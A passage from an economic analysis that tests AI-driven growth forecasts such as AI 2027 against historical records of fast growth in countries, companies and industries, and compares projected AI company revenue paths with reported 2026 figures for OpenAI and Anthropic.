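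Unlike South Korean firms, which could license new methods from Japan or America, AI systems in a scenario like *AI 2027* would have to invent them. If they did so fast enough, the leading economy might grow as fast as Asian economies did while catching up, but we can't tell from the Asian record whether that would happen.

### How often growth speeds up

Big accelerations are fairly common among countries. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched the Penn World Table for accelerations beginning between 1957 and 1992. Their sample had 110 countries, each with at least a million people and twenty years of data. An acceleration had to meet three conditions:

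- output per person grew by at least 3.5 percent a year over eight years
- that rate was at least 2 percentage points higher than before
- output ended above its earlier peak, which excludes pure recoveries

The study found 83 growth accelerations in 60 countries. A typical country had about a one-in-four chance of starting one in any given decade. Growth rose by 4.7 percentage points on average, and after eight years output was almost 40 percent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. One of the 83 was in the United States, where annual growth in output per person rose from 0.9 percent to 3.9 percent from 1961.

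Accelerations were hard to predict. Changes of political regime, favourable export prices and financial liberalisation all made them more likely, but most accelerations followed none of the usual triggers, and most economic reforms led to no acceleration. For the countries that did accelerate, the main statistical model gave an average probability of only 10 percent around the time the acceleration began. Xu (2011), in *Good Estimation or Good Luck?*, repeated the analysis and found that the results were fragile to changes in the sample and the measures.

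Economists also disagree about the role of investment, which matters because AI scenarios rely heavily on it. Hausmann and colleagues found that investment's share of output rose by about 16 percent around the start of an acceleration. Jones and Olken, in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, used a different method and found that take-offs went with large increases in trade, while investment played a negligible part. If Jones and Olken are right, heavy investment has not usually distinguished take-offs from ordinary growth.

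### How long fast growth lasts

Of the 69 accelerations that Hausmann and colleagues could follow further, 37 led to growth of at least 2 percent a year over the following decade. Output per person rose more slowly in 16 cases and fell in the other 16.

Pritchett and Summers studied whether growth rates persist by comparing countries' growth in one decade with their growth in the next. They used data from 66 to 142 countries, depending on the period. The correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, so growth in one decade explained at most 13 percent of the variation in growth in the next. Fast growers tended to slow down and slow growers to speed up, a pattern called *regression to the mean*.

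In its simplest form, the forecast is

expected growth = world average + b × (current growth − world average)

where b measures how much of a country's lead or lag persists. With b at about 0.3, a world average of 2 percent and current growth of 9 percent, expected growth over the next decade is 2 + 0.3 × 7, or 4.1 percent. Simply extending the trend would mean setting b to 1. Booms lasted somewhat longer than slumps, but even the estimate for booms, 0.44, gives only about 5 percent.

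They also listed all 28 episodes since 1950 in which output per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. The median episode lasted nine years, and median growth afterwards was 2.1 percent. Only two episodes ended because growth sped up further, in South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991. The median length leaves out brief booms, because the method could not detect an episode shorter than eight years, and it includes seven episodes that were still under way when the data ended.

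A year or two of exceptionally fast growth in a country is therefore little reason to expect another decade of it. A scenario that extends a boom needs a reason why this one would last. But regression to the mean describes how countries' growth rates move relative to each other. If AI raised growth everywhere, the mean itself would rise, and a sample in which different countries grew fast at different times is weak evidence about whether that can happen.

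### Later followers grew faster, up to a point

Before the First World War, poorer countries caught up slowly by modern standards. Denmark, then poorer than Britain, grew by 1.9 percent a year per person between 1890 and 1916. Growth sped up in several European countries in the late 1950s. According to Hausmann and colleagues, Belgium then grew by 4.5 percent a year over eight years, Finland by 5.0 percent and Denmark by 5.3 percent. Spain reached 8.0 percent and Japan 9.0 percent.

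Later starters probably grew faster because they had more to copy. A country that industrialised in 1960 could adopt electricity, modern steelmaking and mass production together, and could sell to a much larger world market than a country starting in 1890. Growth of 9 percent a year per person had no precedent in 1950, so a forecaster who treated the earlier record as a ceiling would have badly underestimated Japan's growth.

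Japan's rate has been hard to beat, however. In the episodes Pritchett and Summers list, output per person grew by at most 8.4 percent a year in South Korea and 8.6 percent in China. Taiwan and South Korea had decades of faster growth in total output than Japan, but their populations were also growing faster. The economies that followed Japan more clearly surpassed it in how long they sustained fast growth. Growth stayed above 6 percent for 11 years in Japan, 29 in South Korea, 32 in Taiwan and at least 33 in China.

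The record for catch-up growth has risen over time, which shows that growth records can be broken by a wide margin. But a growing stock of foreign technology doesn't help the most technologically advanced country.

### Oil windfalls

The fastest national growth has come from small countries that discovered oil. Guyana, with about 800,000 people, grew by 43.5 percent in 2020, 20.1 percent in 2021, 63.3 percent in 2022, 33.8 percent in 2023 and 43.8 percent in 2024, according to the World Bank. Its output in 2024 was 5.4 times its output in 2019.

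Most of the extra output was oil. The IMF (2025) reports that Guyana's oil output grew by nearly 58 percent in 2024 and the rest of the economy by over 13 percent. Given total growth of 43.8 percent, those rates imply that oil already made up about two-thirds of output. Growth outside the oil sector was itself close to that of East Asia's best years, though oil money paid for much of the construction.

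These booms are the closest match for the special economic zones in *AI 2027* because a new sector starts from almost nothing, needs few local workers and grows with equipment brought in from elsewhere. In 2019, just before its boom, Guyana imported goods worth 93 percent of its GDP and ran a current account deficit of 55 percent of GDP, which foreigners financed. The zones similarly start with goods shipped from the human economy.

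A large country can't import on that scale relative to its size. The growth in Equatorial Guinea's record year also looks small in absolute terms. CEIC's *Equatorial Guinea Gross Domestic Product* gives output of $18.8 billion in 2012, in 2010 dollars. Applying the yearly growth rates backward from that figure gives output of about $0.7 billion in 1996, so the 150 percent growth of 1997 added roughly $1.1 billion. The same amount would add less than one-hundredth of 1 percent to American GDP.

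Growth from an oil windfall also ends once the fields are fully developed. Equatorial Guinea's output peaked in 2012 and had fallen by 37 percent by 2023. Guyana is still growing quickly. *Guyana set to remain Caribbean’s fastest-growing economy* (Guyana Department of Public Information, 2026) cites IMF projections of 16.2 percent growth in 2026 and 19.7 percent in 2027. Growth in a robot economy would not have to end this way, because robots can build more robots. But if the zones ran short of land, minerals or power, their growth could slow just as sharply.

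### Recovery and war

China's output fell by about a quarter between 1958 and 1961, during the Great Leap Forward and the famine it caused. Over the next five years it grew by 9.7 percent a year, slightly faster than in its best five years since 1978. From the 1958 peak to 1966, growth was only 2.3 percent a year.

Recoveries are fast because the workers, skills and much of the equipment already exist. They slow once output returns to its old path. An AI scenario resembles a recovery only if output collapses first. The downturn in the Citrini memo, in which unemployment passes 10 percent, could plausibly lead to a strong rebound, but counting that rebound as growth caused by AI would be a mistake.

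Wartime mobilisation is more relevant because it includes the fastest growth of a large, rich economy. Real US output grew by about 18 percent in 1941, 19 percent in 1942 and 17 percent in 1943, according to the national accounts. The government placed enormous orders for weapons, factories ran extra shifts and unemployment fell from about 15 percent in 1940 to 2 percent in 1943. Output shrank slightly in 1945 and by more than a tenth in 1946.

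War raises output only in countries where the factories survive. *Long term economic growth rates* (2026), a post on the statistics blog freerangestats.info, charts a strong boost to American output per person from the New Deal and the war, and heavy losses in Denmark and Japan. The American figures are uncertain because the government controlled many prices and was the only buyer of tanks and bombers, so statisticians had no market price for much of the extra output.

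The zones in *AI 2027* resemble this mobilisation in that the American and Chinese governments support a rapid build-up out of fear of each other. The main difference is the source of labour. The United States in 1940 had millions of unemployed people to hire, but that supply was limited. AI and robots would be additional workers, and their number could keep growing after everyone who wanted a job had one. That might let a boom last longer than three years, if the robots work as well as the scenario assumes.

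### The record at the frontier

Most scenarios that give dates are about the United States or the whole world, so the fairest comparison is with the leading economy and with world output. In the Maddison Project's current estimates, the United States caught up with Britain in income per person around 1880 and then overtook it. The table gives approximate records for total output. The American figures come from official accounts, and the world figures come from the long-run estimates that economists usually cite, which differ slightly from one another.

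| Economy | Best year | Best five years | Best ten years | Best thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, including the Depression and the war | 19% (1942) | 14% (1939–44) | 10% (1933–43) | 5% (1933–63) |
| United States since 1949 | 9% (1950) | 6% (1961–66) | 5% (1958–68) | 4% (1949–79) |
| World since 1950 | 6–7% (1960s and 1973) | 5–6% (1960s) | 5% (1960s) | 4.5% (1950–80) |

The American record of 10 percent a year over ten years includes both recovery from the bottom of the Great Depression and the war. From the 1929 peak to 1944, growth averaged about 5 percent a year. Peacetime figures are therefore a better guide to how new technology has affected growth in the leading economy. The highest sustained peacetime rate is about 5 percent.

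The world economy grew fastest in the quarter-century after 1950, at just under 5 percent a year, when Western Europe and Japan were rebuilding and catching up. Growth was much slower in earlier centuries, though economists dispute how steadily it sped up.

Growth in the richest countries has also been steady. Pritchett and Summers show that extending Denmark's pre-war growth rate for almost a century would have predicted its income per person in 2010 to within 1 percent. Computers, antibiotics and jet aircraft all arrived during that time. Someone sceptical of explosive growth can reasonably argue that growth will stay just as steady with AI. The counterargument is that none of those inventions could do most human work, so growth may have been steady because of a limit that AI would remove.

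### Problems with the data

**China.** Researchers dispute China's official growth figures, and the Maddison Project uses generally lower estimates by the economist Harry Wu. One reason to prefer Wu's estimates is that the official rates imply that Chinese incomes were substantially below subsistence between 1890 and the early 1950s, which the population could not have survived. This follows because, for a given income in 2011, faster growth since 1950 means a lower income at the start.

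The choice of data can decide whether a forecast succeeded. Pritchett and Summers put China's growth at 9.7 percent a year per person for 2000–10, using an earlier version of the Penn World Table. The later version, used for the records above, gives only 8.9 percent for total output, even though population growth makes total output grow faster than output per person. Their regressions predicted 5.0 percent per person for 2013–23, far below most forecasts at the time. From 2013 to 2019, total output grew nearly 7 percent a year according to official figures, but 3.7 percent according to the later Penn World Table.

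**Output and income.** GDP includes profits that foreign owners take out of the country. In 2024, Guyana had a trade surplus of about 23 percent of GDP but a current account surplus of only 16 percent. The difference is the net amount that left the country as income and transfers. In a more extreme case, Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved intellectual property there. An AI company could cause a similar jump by moving ownership of its models to another country, without anyone producing more.

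A growth record for a small or poor country deserves little trust if it appears in only one dataset, because datasets can differ widely. The World Bank's figure for Equatorial Guinea's growth in 1997 is 150 percent, while the regional central bank's, as quoted by Trading Economics, is 95 percent. For Haiti, Hausmann and colleagues found that output per person after 1990 grew by 12.7 percent a year in the Penn World Table but shrank by 5.0 percent a year in World Bank data.

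Statisticians add up cars, haircuts and computers by weighting each by its price, so measured growth depends on whose prices they use and from which year. Singapore's economy grew by 6.4 percent a year from 1960 to 1966 at national prices, but by 11.8 percent a year in FRED's *Output-side Real GDP at chained Purchasing Power Parities for Singapore*, which uses prices comparable across countries.

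Weights could matter even more for AI, because the price of computing falls so quickly. Suppose an economy produces $5 of computing and $95 of everything else. Over a year, the quantity of computing rises tenfold, its price falls by 90 percent and nothing else changes. At the old prices, output rises from $100 to $145, or 45 percent. At the new prices, it rises from $95.50 to $100, or 4.7 percent. American statisticians take the geometric average of the two growth ratios, 1.45 and 1.047, which gives growth of about 23 percent. That would be a record for the United States, even though people spent the same amount on computing as the year before.

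## Establishing the fastest growth of companies and industries

A company can grow much faster than a country because it can hire people, buy equipment and rent buildings from the rest of the economy. Nobody keeps an official list of the fastest-growing companies. In October 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI compiled an unofficial one by searching the past fifty years for American companies whose revenue had grown tenfold unusually quickly.

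### The fastest companies

Burnham found four companies whose annual revenue grew from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in about three years, which requires average growth of at least 115 percent a year. They were Google (2002–05), Uber (2014–17), the gas exporter Cheniere Energy (2015–18) and the vaccine maker Moderna, whose sales jumped in 2021 because of the pandemic. Only Google went on to reach $100 billion.

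The next tenfold increase took much longer. Burnham found seven American companies that went from about $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and one Chinese company, TikTok's owner ByteDance, that did it faster.

| Company | Years from about $10bn to $100bn | Average growth per year, if exactly tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5 | 58% |
| Tesla, Meta | 7 | 39% |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 | 33% |
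| Walmart | 9 | 29% |
| Google | 10 | 26% |

ByteDance clearly grew the fastest, but its exact growth rate is uncertain. Burnham estimates that its revenue passed $100 billion (in 2024 dollars) in 2024, while FutureSearch puts this in 2023. ByteDance is private and has no published accounts that would settle the date. If the growth took four years instead of five, the average rate would be 78 percent a year.

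These averages include short bursts of faster growth. Nearly all of Nvidia's growth came in two years, when demand for its AI chips more than doubled its revenue each year, starting from about $28 billion. Burnham found only two other companies that more than doubled their revenue in a year from above $10 billion. Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere went from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022 when gas prices soared. Both companies' revenue levelled off and then fell within two years.

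Nvidia's revenue kept rising, to about $216 billion in the year to January 2026. This was eight times its level three years earlier, an average of one doubling per year. No other company of that size seems to have done this. However, Nvidia's growth is an awkward precedent for AI companies because much of it came from spending by those companies and their cloud providers.

Burnham had no complete database of company revenue. He relied largely on three chatbots (GPT-5 Pro, Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think), checked some of their answers by hand and asked readers to send in faster cases. He also excluded growth that came mainly from mergers. A search like this will find most of the famous companies but could miss one that grew faster.

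The American company Enron increased its revenue from $9.2 billion in 1995 to $100.8 billion in 2000, according to *Forget the fraud* (2016), an analysis of Enron as a business. That is growth of 61 percent a year. The Securities and Exchange Commission Historical Society gives revenue of $13.3 billion for 1996, so growth averaged 66 percent a year from 1996 to 2000.

There are good reasons to leave Enron out. It booked the full value of the energy contracts it traded as revenue, whereas a broker would have booked just its fee. Its reported earnings only doubled over the same five years, and its accounts were fraudulent. Even without fraud, booking full contract value can give a mid-sized trading business $100 billion in revenue, so a revenue record means little unless we know what the company counted as revenue.

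### How rare fast growth is

*The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) includes the slow-growing companies that a list of the fastest leaves out. It groups the world's 1,000 largest listed companies by market value from 1950 to 2015 according to their starting sales, and measures their inflation-adjusted sales growth over one, three, five and ten years. The table shows the typical growth rate and the share of companies that grew by more than 45 percent a year.

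| Starting sales, in 2015 dollars | Median yearly growth over three years | Above 45%, one year | Above 45% a year, three years | Above 45% a year, five years | Above 45% a year, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325m | 11.7% | 15.1% | 11.3% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| $700m to $1.25bn | 6.8% | 6.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| $7bn to $12bn | 3.7% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| $12bn to $25bn | 3.0% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
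| Over $25bn | 2.2% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Over $50bn | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A company that grows by 45 percent a year triples its sales in three years. Sales grew faster than that in 42 of the 5,984 three-year periods that began with sales of $7 billion to $12 billion. In the 2,152 periods that began with sales above $50 billion, growth never exceeded 45 percent a year, and it exceeded 40 percent in only two.

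Fast growth in one year is also a weak guide to growth in the next. The correlation between a company's growth in consecutive years was 0.30, and 0.17 between consecutive three-year periods. Company growth regresses to the mean at least as strongly as country growth does.

Mauboussin and colleagues illustrate the method with Tesla. In February 2015 its chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped to grow sales by 50 percent a year for ten years from about $6 billion. No company of that size had sustained even 35 percent for that long. Scepticism was justified, because Musk's rate would have taken Tesla to $231 billion by 2024, 2.4 times its actual revenue of just under $100 billion. But a forecast using the median growth rate for companies of that size, 3.7 percent a year, would have been about $8 billion, a twelfth of the actual figure. Tesla is an example chosen with hindsight, and the median would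 have been far closer for most companies of its size.

The 2016 tables don't show the record because their top category includes all growth above 45 percent. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) covers American public companies from 1950 to 2024 and measures growth without adjusting for inflation. Of almost 3,700 five-year periods that began with sales of $10 billion to $15 billion, none reached average growth of 72.7 percent, the rate OpenAI was projecting. Nor did any of the more than 16,400 periods that began with sales of $6.5 billion or more. Enron's 61 percent is below that rate. The data exclude ByteDance because it isn't an American public company.

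Those counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. For companies starting at $2 billion to $5 billion, there are 18,897 five-year periods but only 2,229 companies, so the average company appears more than eight times. Many of the periods overlap, so one exceptional decade can produce several entries.

A normal distribution also underestimates how often extreme growth occurs. Mauboussin and Callahan calculate that growth of 108 percent a year for five years would be about 9.5 standard deviations above the average, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. They add in a note that real growth rates have fatter tails. About one period in a thousand showed growth of 55 to 60 percent a year, while a normal distribution predicts almost none.

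Mistakes in the data also matter most at the extremes. In the 2016 tables, three ten-year periods that began with sales of $12 billion to $25 billion show growth above 45 percent a year. At that rate, even a company that started at $12 billion would reach sales of more than $490 billion, exceeding the 2015 sales of Walmart, then the world's largest company by sales. These entries are probably mergers or errors.

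Mergers also affect the less extreme figures, because the 2016 tables count sales a company gained by buying another. Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026) reports that most of the all-time leaders in sales growth got there through mergers and acquisitions. Excluding acquired sales, growth above 45 percent is therefore even rarer than the table suggests.

### Later companies have broken earlier records

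In 2017 *The Economist* asked whether investors were too optimistic about Amazon. An analyst had forecast that its sales would grow by 16 percent a year, from $136 billion in 2016 to about $517 billion in 2025. The article pointed out that no company in the 2016 base rates with sales above $100 billion had grown that fast for that long. Amazon's sales reached $514 billion in 2022, close to the forecast for 2025.

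In *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2021) acknowledge this shortcoming in their own earlier work and offer an explanation. Companies increasingly invest in intangible assets such as software and drug formulas. A shop can serve only the customers who fit inside, but a program costs almost nothing to copy, so a successful software company can expand with much less new equipment. It can also lose its customers faster when a better program appears.

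Their data on American companies from 1984 to 2020 mostly fit this pattern. Over five-year periods, median growth was 10.4 percent a year in healthcare and 7.9 percent in technology, where intangible assets matter most, compared with 5.0 percent in manufacturing. Growth rates also varied more within healthcare and technology than within manufacturing. But among companies with sales above $100 billion, technology companies grew by a median of 1.8 percent a year, compared with 2.9 percent for all companies of that size. The technology figure is based on only 49 overlapping periods, so the difference may be due to chance, but it gives little support to the idea that software companies avoid the usual slowdown as they get larger.

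FutureSearch estimates that the time technology companies take to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue falls by about 40 percent per decade. It lists 28 years for Microsoft, 18 for Amazon, 14 for Google, 11 for Facebook and 6 for ByteDance.

Some of the decline would appear even if companies weren't growing faster, because slower companies that reached $1 billion recently haven't had time to join the list. A company that first earned $1 billion in 2017 can be on it only if it needed less than a decade. The decline also depends on the starting dates. FutureSearch counts Amazon from 1997, when its sales were only about $150 million. Amazon took 16 years to grow from $1 billion in 1999 to $100 billion in 2015. Walmart, which isn't on the list, took about 17 years from 1980, so Amazon was only about one year faster.

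Google, Facebook and ByteDance clearly grew faster, so the record has been broken. A forecaster should expect it to be broken again, but has no good basis for saying when or by how much.

### Choices that move the record

Starting size has the largest effect on the growth record. Moderna's revenue rose 23-fold, from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, and no company starting above $10 billion has come close. Round-number thresholds can also obscure relevant cases. Nvidia's growth from $10 billion to $100 billion over eight years looks ordinary, but its growth from $27 billion to $216 billion over three years is the most impressive in this history. It is therefore better to compare the company in a scenario with others that started near its size than to rely on round numbers.

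Inflation matters mainly because it changes which companies belong in the comparison. Enron's $9.2 billion in 1995 was worth about $19 billion in 2024 dollars. In a table with fixed thresholds in nominal dollars, Enron appears beside companies half its real size.

Burnham suggests that share of GDP might be a better measure. It probably is for AI scenarios, because they concern how much of the economy's spending a company can win. Revenue of $100 billion was about 1.2 percent of American GDP in 1997 but only 0.34 percent in 2024, so recent companies' speed in reaching it is less surprising. Measuring by share of GDP also lowers companies' growth rates a little. If nominal GDP grows by 5 percent a year, a company whose revenue rises tenfold in seven years becomes about seven times as large relative to GDP.

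A scenario in which revenue triples several years in a row should be compared with companies whose customers kept buying. Google and Nvidia qualify, while Moderna, Gilead and Cheniere are evidence only that revenue can grow extraordinarily fast in a single year. When gas prices double, a gas exporter can double its revenue with the same terminals and staff, so Cheniere's 2022 growth is poor evidence of how fast a company can build things or find customers. Moderna did have to make and deliver hundreds of millions of doses, but demand faded with the pandemic, and its revenue had fallen to about $3 billion by 2024.

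A company can also grow by taking customers from a rival. Suppose a market has two companies, one with revenue of $9 billion and one with $1 billion. A year later they have $12 billion and $8 billion. The smaller one has grown eightfold, but customers are spending only twice as much in total. You and Bye add Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's for this reason, since Anthropic started out smaller and overtook OpenAI. The right comparison for a forecast about one company, such as OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, is with single companies, while a forecast about total spending on AI should be compared with whole industries.

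### Wartime aircraft

The American aircraft industry during the Second World War probably had the fastest growth of any large industry on record. In 1939 it made aircraft and parts worth about $280 million. In 1944 its production was worth $16.7 billion, according to the Aircraft Industries Association of America's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945). That is a sixtyfold increase in five years, or 127 percent a year. Other estimates for 1939 are nearer $225 million, which would make growth slightly faster.

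Physical output grew too, so this was more than a rise in prices. American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. The Aerospace Industries Association records that the aircraft industry rose from 44th to first in the country by value of production.

If value added was still about two-thirds of aircraft production in 1944, it was roughly $11 billion, or 5 percent of GDP, up from 0.2 percent in 1939. The true share may have been lower, because a 1944 total that includes both engines and finished aircraft could count some parts twice.

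*AI 2027* describes special economic zones that double in about a year. That rate has a precedent in the aircraft industry, which grew faster on average for five years and reached about a twentieth of a large economy. No national economy has come near that rate over five years.

The aircraft industry grew by adding workers and raising output per worker. Employment rose from under 100,000 in January 1940 to 2.1 million in late 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944). The weight of airframes produced per employee rose from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944. Factory floor space grew from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 175 million at the end of 1943. The federal government paid for 92 percent of the $3.8 billion programme of new plants begun from mid-1940.

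This growth depended on the military buying almost any number of aircraft, and by the spring of 1944 it had more than it could use. The industry had followed the same course on a smaller scale around the First World War. Deliveries to the government and exports rose from 411 aircraft in 1916 to 14,020 in 1918, then fell to 780 in 1919.

Field (2018) argues in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* that wartime mass production had little relevance for the postwar economy, because the mix of products and the relative costs of making them were unique to the war. If he is right, the aircraft boom is good evidence of how fast an industry can expand, but it gives little reason to think that such an expansion speeds up long-run growth. Even during the war, the increase in the industry's value added was only about 8 percent of the rise in nominal GDP between 1939 and 1944.

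### Industries in peacetime

Value-added figures are scarce for most industries' early years, so the comparison uses whatever measure of output is available. The growth figures below come from standard historical series and trade statistics. The GDP shares are rough and refer to each industry's peak, which often came decades after its fastest growth.

| Industry | Measure | Period | Multiple | Growth per year | Share of GDP at its peak |
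|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | Value of production | 1939–44 | ×60 | 127% | About 5% |
| US internet advertising | Revenue | 1996–2000 | ×30 | 135% | About 1% in revenue, still rising |
| US cars | Number made | 1900–16 | ×364 | 45% | 2–3% |
| Semiconductors, worldwide | Sales | 1985–95 | ×6.7 | 21% | Under 1% of world GDP in sales, up to 2025 |
| US electricity | Kilowatt-hours | 1902–12 | ×4.1 | 15% | About 2% |
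| US railways | Miles of line | 1840–60 | ×11 | 13% | 5–7% |

Some of these measures understate growth. Railway traffic rose faster than mileage because each line carried more trains, and the number of transistors sold rose far faster than chip makers' revenue because the price per transistor collapsed.

Internet advertising has the highest growth rate in the table, but it started from $267 million in 1996 and had reached only $8 billion by 2000, less than one-tenth of 1 percent of GDP. Revenue then fell by a quarter in two years when the dot-com bubble burst. It approached 1 percent of GDP only in the 2020s.

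Railways took up a larger share of the economy than any other industry in the table, but their network took twenty years to grow elevenfold. Each new line needed land, iron and large crews of labourers, and much of the work had to be finished before the line earned anything.

Car manufacturing is the best peacetime precedent for an industry that grew quickly and became large. American factories made about 4,200 cars in 1900 and 1.5 million in 1916, an average increase of 45 percent a year. By then, annual output was worth almost 2 percent of GDP at factory prices. Falling prices helped. The cheapest Model T cost $850 in 1908 and less than half as much in 1916. Growth slowed to about 9 percent a year between 1916 and 1929, as more of the families who could afford a car already had one.

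## Testing the revenue paths against the record and the outcome

In *AI 2027*, the leading company's revenue run rate rises from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to about $100 billion by mid-2027. When the scenario came out in April 2025, no company of that size was known to have grown more than fivefold in eighteen months. Even some of the people who worked on the forecast expected the real figure to be lower.

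### What people expected in 2025

FutureSearch asked what OpenAI would have to sell to reach $100 billion in revenue, and concluded that it would mostly be agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks with little supervision.

| Source of revenue | Run rate, early 2025 | Run rate, mid-2027 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $3.8bn | $14.5bn | ×3.8 |
| Tools for businesses | $2.3bn | $17.4bn | ×7.6 |
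| Agents | $0.5bn | $62.6bn | ×125 |
| Total | $6.6bn | $94.5bn | ×14 |

FutureSearch gives the total as $99 billion in its text, $4.5 billion more than the rows of its table add up to. The difference may be sales to developers, which have no row in the table. Agents make up about two-thirds of either total, and without them OpenAI's revenue would be only about $32 billion. The agents would work as personal assistants, customer service staff, analysts, programmers and researchers, and would be priced by comparison with the salaries of the people they replace.

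This described how OpenAI could reach $100 billion, but FutureSearch didn't think it would. In Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, gave a 90 percent range of $10 billion to $90 billion for OpenAI's revenue in 2027. FutureSearch later narrowed this to between $11 billion and $70 billion, with a median of $41 billion. Schwarz expected free rivals to squeeze ChatGPT. He was just as doubtful about the API, which developers pay to use so they can build a model into their own software. They could switch to a cheaper provider "on a dime". He thought this made Anthropic vulnerable, since it depended heavily on API sales.

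In *Comments on “AI 2027”*, a critic on the forum LessWrong went further and called revenue of $140 billion in 2027 implausible, because OpenAI itself didn't expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. FutureSearch had also put the number of paying ChatGPT users at 27 million, when it was actually 20 million, and seemed to assume that OpenAI would have the market for agents almost to itself. Software contracts worth $100,000 or more often take longer to close than OpenBrain's technical lead of three to nine months, so the lead might end before it produced many sales. The critic also doubted that OpenAI could ever again raise as much money as it just had.

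Members of the *AI 2027* team replied that $140 billion was never their median forecast. The story follows a fast path that they considered plausible. If the critic only meant that $140 billion was too high as an all-things-considered guess, they wrote, "then I think we all agree!" But if AI became as capable as it does in the story, they thought the figure might be too low. The critic answered that the objection already assumed those capabilities, so the disagreement was about how quickly better AI turns into sales.

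The team also pointed out that OpenBrain is roughly whichever company earns the most, so OpenAI's own forecast is the wrong comparison. If three companies each had an independent 20 percent chance of reaching some target, the chance that at least one would reach it would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. AI companies' fortunes are linked, so the actual difference is smaller, but a forecast for the leader should still be higher than a forecast for any company named in advance.

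In October 2025, Burnham, who compiled the list of record-breaking companies for Epoch AI, judged that OpenAI probably wouldn't meet its plan to reach about $100 billion in revenue in 2028. None of the American companies he found had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in less than seven years, and OpenAI was planning to do it in about three.

### What the companies earned

OpenAI ended 2025 with a revenue run rate of about $20 billion. The rate had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to You and Bye, and reached about $50 billion at the end of September. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up nearly 50 percent from the second quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI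 Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

Anthropic started 2026 with less than half of OpenAI's run rate and then overtook it. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 and topped $65 billion by the end of July. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a run rate of about $81 billion on 31 October, citing an amendment to the company's share prospectus. Recognised revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier.

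The evidence is better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. American companies can be sued for false statements in a prospectus, although the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the information "is not complete and may be changed". OpenAI is still private, its figures come from anonymous sources, and it declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate.

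Anthropic's run rates are consistent with its accounts. A run rate of $65 billion at the end of July implies sales of about $5.4 billion that month. Ehsan calculates a run rate of $71 billion at the end of September, which implies about $5.9 billion for that month. If August's sales fell between the two, the quarter's total was about $17 billion, almost exactly what the company booked.

### Comparison with *AI 2027*

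OpenBrain's run rate grows by a factor of 3.1 in 2026, which is equivalent to a factor of 2.5 over ten months. Anthropic's grew by a factor of 9 in the same ten months, which would be a factor of 14 over a full year at that pace.

That comparison slightly favors the actual outcome, because Anthropic wasn't the leader when the year began. The leader's run rate rose about fourfold, from $20 billion (OpenAI) to $81 billion (Anthropic). The table assumes that OpenBrain grows by the same percentage every month.

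| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's run rate, end of 2025 | $18bn | $20bn (OpenAI) |
| Leader's run rate, end of October 2026 | $46bn | $81bn (Anthropic) |
| Growth of leader's run rate over those ten months | ×2.5 | ×4 |
| Run rate at the end of November 2026 | $50bn | $50bn (OpenAI, no longer the leader) |
| Leader's revenue for 2026 | $35bn | $53bn to $56bn (Anthropic, estimated) |

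OpenBrain doesn't reach a run rate of $81 billion until late April 2027, so the real leader was about six months ahead of the scenario. OpenAI was almost exactly on OpenBrain's path, even though it had lost the lead and its investors were worried about its growth.

Both estimates of Anthropic's 2026 revenue start from the $33.2 billion it booked in the first nine months. The October run rate implies about $6.75 billion more. That brings the total to about $40 billion by the end of October, which is already more than OpenBrain earns in the whole year. The lower estimate assumes that sales in November and December match October's. The higher one assumes that they keep growing by 14 percent a month, as they did in October.

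The critic was therefore wrong about how fast revenue could grow, at least up to late 2026. You and Bye suggest that growth accelerated in 2026 because coding agents became good enough around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, which fits FutureSearch's bet on agents. But the company that gained most was the one whose dependence on developers had worried Schwarz. FutureSearch's median forecast of $41 billion for OpenAI in 2027 also looks low, since OpenAI would earn about $50 billion that year even if it didn't grow at all.

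*Situational Awareness* was too optimistic about AI revenue. Aschenbrenner expected one big technology company to reach an AI revenue run rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. In the spring, *How did Leo do* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum review of his predictions, called this his clearest miss and put the highest figure so far at $60 billion. A commenter objected that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't so bad. Anthropic's run rate in mid-2026 was between the $47 billion it announced in May and the $65 billion it passed in July. If it keeps growing at its average pace since July, it will reach $100 billion in January 2027, about half a year late. That would make the forecast wrong about the date, but a near miss as a test of whether such growth is possible.

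### Which records have fallen

Run rates can't settle whether a company has broken a record, because the older records are for full years of revenue.

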